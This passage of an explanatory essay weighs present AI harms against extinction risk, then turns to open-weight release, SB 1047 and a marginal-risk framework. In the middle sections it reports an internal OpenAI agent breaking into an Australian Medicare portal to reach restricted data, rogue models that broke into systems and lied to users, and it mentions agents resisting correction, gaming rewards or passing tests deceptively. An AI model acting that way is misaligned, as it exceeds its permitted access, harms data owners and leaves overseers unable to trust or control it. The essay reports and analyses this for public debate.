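Researchers who put present harms first usually give some mix of four reasons. They argue that present harms are certain and measurable, and that these harms fall mainly on people with little power. They also argue that talk of extinction distracts from these harms and flatters the companies that cause them, and that dealing with present harms builds the laws, agencies and expertise also needed for later problems. These claims require different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

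### Harms that people can measure

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed harms that people have already suffered: wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that unknowns grow exponentially the further ahead we forecast, so planning around distant ones is impractical.

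Certainty matters partly because people can test whether a remedy works on a harm they can already observe. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. An editor who added a fact-checking step could count the errors again to see whether it had helped. Nobody can check in the same way whether a research project has made human extinction less likely.

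People who put future catastrophe first usually argue by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do. If a project lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, which is more than most projects could save. But the project might also raise the risk, for example by teaching companies how to build more capable systems. If it is about as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, and by a similar amount, its expected benefit is close to zero however many lives are at stake.

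*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The title suggests the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious examination. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction merely because it is uncertain. The principle is a reason to study the risk, but it does not show how to divide money between that study and preventing wrongful arrests, which depends on whether anyone has a project that would probably reduce the risk.

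### People with little power

Gebru and colleagues put more weight on who suffers the harm. Their statement mentions immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers who developed post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. These people did not choose the systems that affect them and have little chance of changing them. Legislators and markets may neglect them for the same reason, so even a little extra attention could help them greatly.

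The statement blames "longtermism", the view that shaping the distant future is a key moral priority, for ignoring people such as immigrants and gig workers. But a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody within thirty years is mostly worried about people alive today, including these groups. So this argument doesn't settle which risk is more urgent unless extinction is far off or very unlikely.

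It has more force on the question of who should decide. Gebru and colleagues wanted the people most affected to have a say, rather than leave decisions to technology executives or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. Someone who puts extinction first could easily agree.

### What the critics of the pause letter wanted

Gebru and colleagues rejected the framing of the March 2023 letter, but their proposals were in some ways stricter than the pause it called for. The pause would have been temporary and covered only the largest new models, while the transparency and accountability rules they wanted would be permanent and also cover systems already on the market. Companies would have to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and make clear when media was synthetic.

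They exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because its proposals on liability and watermarks addressed some of them. Their complaint makes more sense as a criticism of emphasis, since the letter opened by discussing powerful digital minds and mentioned liability near the end.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter they then wrote. They agreed with the letter that misinformation, effects on work and safety were among the main risks, but thought it had chosen a futuristic version of each. They thought the real misinformation problem was people relying on chatbots that produce plausible falsehoods, rather than the floods of propaganda the letter warned of. Where the letter warned of machines taking all the jobs, they pointed to companies using artists'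 work without payment and to the workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. In response to its warning about losing control of civilisation, they pointed out that attackers could already extract confidential information from almost every chatbot.

They pointed out that pausing new models would do nothing about those already in use. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules adapted to each application, and suggested taxing AI companies to pay for the arts. Neither reply included a call to develop AI faster.

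The two replies also disagree about which harms are already happening, so "present harm" is a less objective category than it sounds, even among people who agree that it should come first. Gebru and colleagues counted the explosion of synthetic media among the ongoing harms. Kapoor and Narayanan considered malicious disinformation speculative, because it is easy to produce but hard to get people to see, and they knew of no prominent case of anyone using language models for it. Yet AI researchers in UCL's survey a year later picked misinformation more often than any other bad effect.

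### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics in 2023 said that attention to extinction came at the expense of present concerns. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, the non-profit's managing director, Sarah Myers West, said that hypothetical risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that worries from science fiction had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources".

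The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they answered all three questions.

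The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted *P* value is roughly the probability that a change at least this large would arise by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses in the study. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
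| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently make people take immediate harms less seriously, and in February they made people take them more seriously. The best evidence of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger June study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi report an uncorrected *P* value of 0.45 for June, which implies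 a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely but a smaller one is possible.

The impact ratings are also a little suspicious. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally significant if they happened. Few people can really believe that a catastrophe for humanity and a rise in biased decisions would do equal damage, so the ten-point scale was probably too crude to capture the difference.

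In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. This caution is right, because the participants reacted to five headlines, not to years of news coverage, and could rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them. Experiments on the public can't measure the trade-offs that institutions face when money and time are limited. A foundation that spends a million dollars on research into AI takeover can't spend the same million on studying wrongful arrests, and a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between the two subjects.

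### Money and legislative time

There is much less evidence on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, considers the question unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. It also accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not cover funding or regulators' attention.

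In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction claim into steps and ask for evidence of each. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but its examples are easy to check. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The main example in favour of the distraction claim is Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk.

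Swoboda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. These findings rule out the most extreme version of the claim, in which present harms are ignored entirely. They don't show that such harms received as much money or time as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare the same funders or committees before and after they took up existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues don't do.

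The *Nature* editorial is one source of the claim that talk of extinction flatters companies. According to the extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets executives dominate the discussion. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, which seems more plausible than the idea that the fear attracted investors.

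They also say that frightening the public about its own products is a risky strategy for a company. In October 2026, for example, Idaho sued OpenAI over, among other things, "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

People who want stricter rules may not gain much from warning about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they had an interest in finding a message that works. Their findings still give people who fear a catastrophe a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

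### Harms in 2026

Idaho was one of at least eight American states suing OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general alleged in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company had hidden serious risks and suppressed internal warnings.

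OpenAI has yet to answer these accusations at trial, and the states have an interest in describing the harm vividly. All the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. But in October the watchdog Common Sense Media said that some of those protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until it could offer them a safe version. OpenAI says it has built safeguards for children and will keep improving them.

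The October suits also accuse OpenAI of producing rogue models that broke into other companies' systems and lied to their users. So the same complaints, under the same laws, cover both harm to a distressed teenager and an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes. In 2023 most people in this debate would have classed the first as a present harm and the second as a future risk.

### Agents that break in

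The best-documented incident happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending at the request of someone at the company. After failing to get restricted data from one public body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health-insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

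Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past training and test runs. The team emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Agency staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI reported no evidence that its AI agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same when he made the breach public, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

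There were other cases besides this one and the July break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six reports that the company released in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four more from October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical", and it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The company told reporters that its review had found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident.

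Other developers' agents misbehave too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. Since companies choose what to publish, outsiders cannot work out how common such behaviour is.

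Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in 2023 that attackers would take over people's AI assistants and use them to steal data or shut down systems. But in the Medicare case, no attacker took over the agent, and nobody had told it to break in. It pursued an ordinary goal by means its developers had not intended, which is how people who fear losing control of AI have long expected trouble to begin.

The agent did little damage, and the incident was very far from a catastrophe. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", which fits a case where OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards. The breach can be both corporate negligence and an early failure of control. It is no longer speculative that AI systems can act against their developers' intentions, though it is still speculative that such behaviour will become unstoppable.

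### Institutions for later problems

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the history of technology shows the greatest risks come from the people who control it. If that's true of AI, an agency that can make a company reveal what its chatbot does to teenagers will also be useful when the company builds something more dangerous.

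The American lawsuits are some evidence for this. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, which resolved claims by nearly every state. The same month, a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face break-in (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). By October states were suing OpenAI. Officials who had learned to act together against social media companies could turn fairly quickly to AI agents, using laws that weren't written with such agents in mind.

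But lawsuits come after the harm. The victim of the Medicare breach also did not notice it for almost three months, and Australia's government does not expect to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation until 2027. Institutions that deal with present harms can help with later harms that give some warning and do limited damage at first.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that the way to prevent an AI catastrophe is to correct familiar human failings such as carelessness and greed, which are worth correcting anyway. They agree that this would reduce many serious risks, but object that someone has to study catastrophic scenarios to know which failings matter most. A rule against biased lending data, for instance, may do nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment. The argument therefore supports building institutions now, but not postponing work on catastrophic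 risk.

### One field or two?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) try to join the two agendas. They think equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt forecasts of catastrophe resist safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer.

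To show that the field is already broad, they searched two research databases on 1 November 2023 for papers combining terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After reading and filtering, they kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, including models whose workings nobody understands, followed by badly specified systems and a lack of control over what systems do. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent resisting correction or tampering with its own reward.

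Some of this breadth comes from the method. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and a paper on classifying blurred photographs may use it even if its authors don't consider themselves safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out most work that had not been peer reviewed and all discussion on online forums, where much of the thinking about existential risk appears. They acknowledge both omissions.

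Their better argument is that the same techniques serve both agendas. Methods for keeping an agent within limits while it learns can stop a warehouse robot from hitting someone, and may also help contain a much more capable system. The incidents of 2026 support this, because preventing another Medicare breach requires the containment and monitoring that both groups want.

A broad definition of AI safety can also hide gaps in the research. If 383 papers count as AI safety and only the smallest group concerns agents that resist correction, the size of the field is little evidence that anyone is ready for such agents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't claim that it is. They write that they don't want to diminish existential risk, and that a more open field would help people examine it from fresh perspectives.

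### Prevention before the harm is visible

Some researchers object that a policy of dealing with harms once they are visible will fail when it matters most. Swoboda and colleagues point out that *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every intellectual task, might leave no second attempt. They add that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that some leading researchers must be badly wrong, and they take this as a reason for more precaution.

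*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who discuss AI risk in public, found six speakers who argued that complacency was delaying AI safety, for example because humanity responds only to immediate crises. Only one argued that speculation obscures present harms. These counts are some indication of who gets invited to speak, but not of which side is right.

Whether waiting is dangerous depends on how fast the danger grows and how fast a government can respond. Suppose a government needs two years after the first visible harm to pass and enforce a law. If the danger takes ten years to grow from a small incident into something irreversible, the government can wait for the incident, but if it takes one year, the law will come too late. OpenAI's results on research tasks suggest that AI's abilities are changing fast enough to make the shorter period worth considering.

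People who act before any harm is visible have to guess what form it will take. A law written in 2023 to prevent AI-made propaganda would not have protected the Medicare portal. The recent incidents make the guessing easier. A researcher who distrusts every forecast about superintelligence can now support strict limits on what agents may access during training, because agents have already broken into other people's computers. But a system that behaved well in every test until people could no longer stop it would give no such warning, and evidence of present harms cannot settle how much to spend on guarding against that.

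## Why do many of them support open release?

Most of UCL's respondents agreed that advanced models should be open-source, and many academics have signed statements defending openness. Some of them need the weights for their own research. Others worry more about a few companies controlling AI than about what strangers might do with it. Open release does reduce a developer's control over a model. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI could still change what its agents had access to because it ran them on its own systems, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that option for every copy.

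### Research that needs the weights

Companies usually let outsiders use a closed model only by sending it text and reading its replies. This is enough to measure how often the model makes mistakes, but often not enough to find out why. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal workings produce its output, need to read the numbers inside the model and sometimes change them.

In 2022, for example, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues investigated where a language model stores facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. They scrambled part of the input so that the model got the answer wrong, then restored its internal signals one at a time to see which brought the right answer back. When they altered the weights at the location this identified, the model began to write about the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which anyone could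 download, whereas nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have done the same with GPT-3.

Open weights also make it easier to repeat an experiment. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept access open for them, but they still depended on its permission. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that closed developers undermine reproducibility by regularly retiring models, and that safety filters can make some research impossible. One team, for example, wanted to simulate how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have suppressed.

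Many scientific questions, though, require more than the weights. A researcher who wants to know whether a model picked up a bias from its training data, or had already seen the test questions, needs that data. Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists a few model families that come with data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI. Most of the famous families, including Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi, offer only weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

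So the scientific argument supports full open source better than it supports the releases people argue about. The research also doesn't always require the newest model, since GPT-2 XL was three years old when Meng and his colleagues experimented on it. A company could meet some of researchers' needs by letting selected researchers examine a closed model's internals, but it would then be choosing its own examiners.

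### Scrutiny by outsiders

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion images, linked to over a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. Thiel could search the dataset because the German non-profit LAION had published it, and LAION withdrew it after his report. No outsider could have run the same check on a closed image generator's training data. But people had already downloaded models trained on LAION-5B, and withdrawing the dataset did not affect those copies.

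Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders, especially those from groups that suffer the harm, notice problems developers miss. One of their examples is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than they did for lighter-skinned men. Those systems were closed, and Buolamwini and Gebru tested them by submitting photographs, so a good deal of scrutiny requires only the freedom to test a system. Having the weights also gives critics independence, because a company can't cut off a critic who has her own copy or quietly change the model before she publishes.

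Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which developers of the major open models also tended to disclose more about their work than closed developers did. But they warn that people can't learn from the weights alone who labelled the data, how much energy training used or how the finished model is being used.

### Competition and the concentration of power

A company that controls a closed model decides what the model will and won't do for everyone who uses it. LeCun expects most people to get their information through AI assistants eventually, and this control would then give a few firms in one or two countries a lot of influence. He argues that open models would let people build assistants for many languages, values and interests.

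Governments can also control who uses a closed model. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press at a trade fair in Paris. A European hospital that had built a service on one of these models could have lost that service, but with downloaded weights it would still have had a working copy of the model.

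The economic argument is that open weights let small companies skip training, the most expensive step. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and a start-up could download the weights without paying any of this. In July 2026, American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called such a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

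Open models do much less to reduce concentration elsewhere in the industry. Everyone who trains or runs a large model still needs chips and data centres from a handful of firms, and Kapoor and colleagues think open release is unlikely to change this. Open release may even benefit the chipmakers. Nvidia, which sells most of the processors used for AI, organised the industry's open letter against restrictions that July. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become the focus of coverage, and that Anthropic did not sign.

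Kapoor and colleagues also worry about monoculture, in which so many products depend on one model that they all fail in the same way. They compare it to the security flaws researchers found in Intel and ARM processors in 2018, which put a large share of the world's computers at risk at once. Open models may lead to more varied systems because people can modify them. But if thousands of companies make only slight changes to the same popular open model, their products will share its flaws too.

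### Access for poorer universities and countries

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants by photographing a leaf with a phone. This works without a signal because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A closed model that ran only in a company's data centre would be useless in a field with no connection.

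Another of Mozilla's examples is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence is meant to keep control of the recordings with the communities that gave them. So people who value openness because it gives them control may also want to keep some things closed.

These are small, specialised models, and few people think them dangerous. The most capable open models are harder for poor institutions to use. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory would require eighteen of the 80-gigabyte processors that Meta used to train Llama 2. Most universities are short of computing power and would have to rent it.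 They could still benefit, because many firms can compete to host an open model. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a common index, at 60 per cent of the price.

### Marginal risk, step by step

All these benefits could still be too small if open models also made it much easier to hurt people. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is the marginal risk, and that most research on misuse had failed to measure it. A study may show that an open model can explain how a dangerous virus spreads, for example, without asking whether the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They propose six steps, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. Applied to spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email tailored to a particular person, they work roughly as follows:

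1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Suppose a small criminal gang uses a language model to write to individual employees of a company, hoping to get their passwords.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. Criminals have sent such emails for decades, and can write them by hand or with a closed chatbot.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, and many employers ask for a second proof of identity besides the password.
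4. Look for evidence of the marginal risk, which here means how many more people the gang deceives with an open model than without one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against any added risk, for instance by building better filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
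6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adopt them.

Some invented numbers show why the fourth step is hard. If the gang sends *n* emails, a share *f* gets past the filters, and a share *d* of the people who receive one are deceived, the expected number of victims is

*n* × *f* × *d*.

Suppose a phishing gang sends 100,000 emails, 5 per cent get through, and 1 per cent of the recipients fall for a message written by hand. That gives 50 victims. If an open model writes emails that deceive 2 per cent, there are 100 victims, and the marginal risk seems to be 50. But if the gang could have deceived 1.9 per cent with a closed chatbot, the open model adds only five. And if email services respond by halving the share that gets through, the total falls back to 50.

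Almost every number in this calculation can change as models improve. A more capable model could research each target, answer replies and keep up a conversation for weeks, which raises both *n* and *d*. It could also help people write better filters, so *f* might rise or fall. The comparison with closed models changes too, because a company can watch for criminals and cut them off. Suppose that better models, open or closed, deceive 4 per cent of recipients, but a closed provider cuts the gang off after a tenth of its emails, and the gang writes the rest by hand. The gang then deceives 65 people with the closed model and 200 with the open one. The marginal risk has risen from five to 135, largely because losing access to the model now makes the gang much less effective.

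The choice of baseline also causes a problem when many developers release models in turn. If each new open model adds ten victims to what the previous one made possible, each developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, even though ten releases add a hundred victims. The framework can account for this if people compare each release with a world that has no open models, as the second step suggests, but a developer deciding whether to publish will naturally compare its model with what is already available.

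Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. The study of spear phishing, for instance, did not cover existing defences. They conclude that none of these six studies was enough to show that open models increased the danger, but not that the studies were wrong.

Their own two analyses reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from software that automatically finds security flaws to be low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way and because defenders rely on such tools too. But they considered the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people considerable. Users had adapted open image generators to depict particular individuals, which took no Photoshop skill, and there had already been victims. The models could run on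 a laptop or a phone, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against versions made for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

The 25 authors included Dawn Song, who had signed the extinction statement, and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, all of which had an interest in open models. They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, so the framework will offer little reassurance to people who worry mainly about those. But its requirement of a clear threat and a clear baseline is just as reasonable for those scenarios.

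### What researchers said about sharing

Researchers who support openness don't necessarily support releasing everything. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw three of seven aspects of research, such as the code or the training data, and rated how openly researchers should share each one, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

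Eighty-four per cent of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, rather than required, to share code, data and models. The 22 per cent chose the strongest option available, and many of the others still favoured sharing. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry.

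In the same survey, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. Most of these agreed only somewhat. The proposed review was a serious discussion of the ethics, which is much weaker than a veto. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to agree.

When respondents gave these answers, OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. Few other trained models seemed capable of harm, so respondents who didn't insist on sharing them may have been thinking of the effort involved or of commercial secrets. In 2024, most of UCL's respondents endorsed open-source advanced models, but they were answering a different question, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion had changed.

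### The openness statement of 2023

On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its more than 70 signatories included LeCun and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who has founded several AI companies. They accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said that proprietary technology could be abused too, and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called it naive at best, and dangerous at worst, to think that only tight corporate control could protect society. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

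The historical argument comes mostly from software. Volunteers and rival firms find flaws in open-source programs such as Linux, the developers issue a correction, and users install it. This works because the people at risk are the ones who need to install the update. The argument applies well to a model that gives biased answers, since anyone using it in good faith will want the better version, but badly to a model that helps criminals, because they can keep the old one.

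The statement named no capability that would make a model too dangerous to release. The signatories said they disagreed with one another about how developers should manage and release open AI, and acknowledging this probably helped the statement attract so many of them.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, forced people to be more specific about open release. The final version of the bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

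Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test each model before releasing it, hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. They would also have had to be able to shut down every copy under their control. The bill would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. The bill would also have set up a public computing cluster, partly for university researchers.

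Academics campaigned both for and against the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 to support it, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They argued that it would affect only companies spending enormous sums on a model, and that the largest of these had already promised to run similar tests voluntarily.

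Faculty and students at the University of California, with colleagues elsewhere, signed a letter against California's AI bill, SB 1047. They feared that companies would stop releasing the open models their research depended on, and doubted that anyone could yet predict scientifically whether a model would cause a catastrophe. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures did much to start the modern boom in machine learning, also objected in *Fortune* that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model its maker might have to shut down.

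Wiener had answered part of this criticism by limiting the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled, so it didn't require anyone to recall published weights. The $100 million threshold also exempted almost every university. The worry about responsibility was better founded. A developer of open weights would have had to take reasonable care that versions modified by other people did not cause critical harm, unless those people had spent more than $10 million on the changes. Nobody could say in advance what a court would consider reasonable. A cautious legal department might well have advised against releasing the largest models, and universities would then have lost access to them without being subject to the law themselves. Whether that would have been bad depends on how dangerous those models were, which the two sides disagreed about.

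The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Besides his concern about smaller models, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 has no shutdown rule and does not forbid the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Since SB 1047 never took effect, its opponents' prediction about open models remains untested.

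### What developers cannot take back

The main argument against open weights is that release is irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can restrict the model the same day. If it has published the weights, it can stop offering the download, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Rules on who may use the weights are also hard to enforce. Meta made its first LLaMA model available only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week people without approval were sharing copies online.

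Safeguards are also weaker in an open model. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban customers. People who have the weights can modify the model so that it no longer refuses, and the developer won't know what they use it for. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but add that safeguards on closed models also fail, and that some closed providers let customers modify models in ways that weaken the safeguards. The difference still matters, because a closed provider can repair a safeguard once it learns of the failure.

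Because an open release can't be undone, uncertainty about its effects is a reason to wait. A developer who holds a model back for six months can still release it afterwards, and will know more by then about what similar models have done. But researchers and small companies go without the model in the meantime, and the delay achieves little if somebody else has already published an equally capable one.

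### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the shrinking lag

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3 that it had tried to make less dangerous before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

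| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, which Moonshot had published about three months earlier. The additional training made the model much better at programming, and apparently at hacking too. Exploiting a flaw requires much the same skill as understanding and repairing a program, so a developer probably can't completely remove a model's ability to hack without making it worse at programming.

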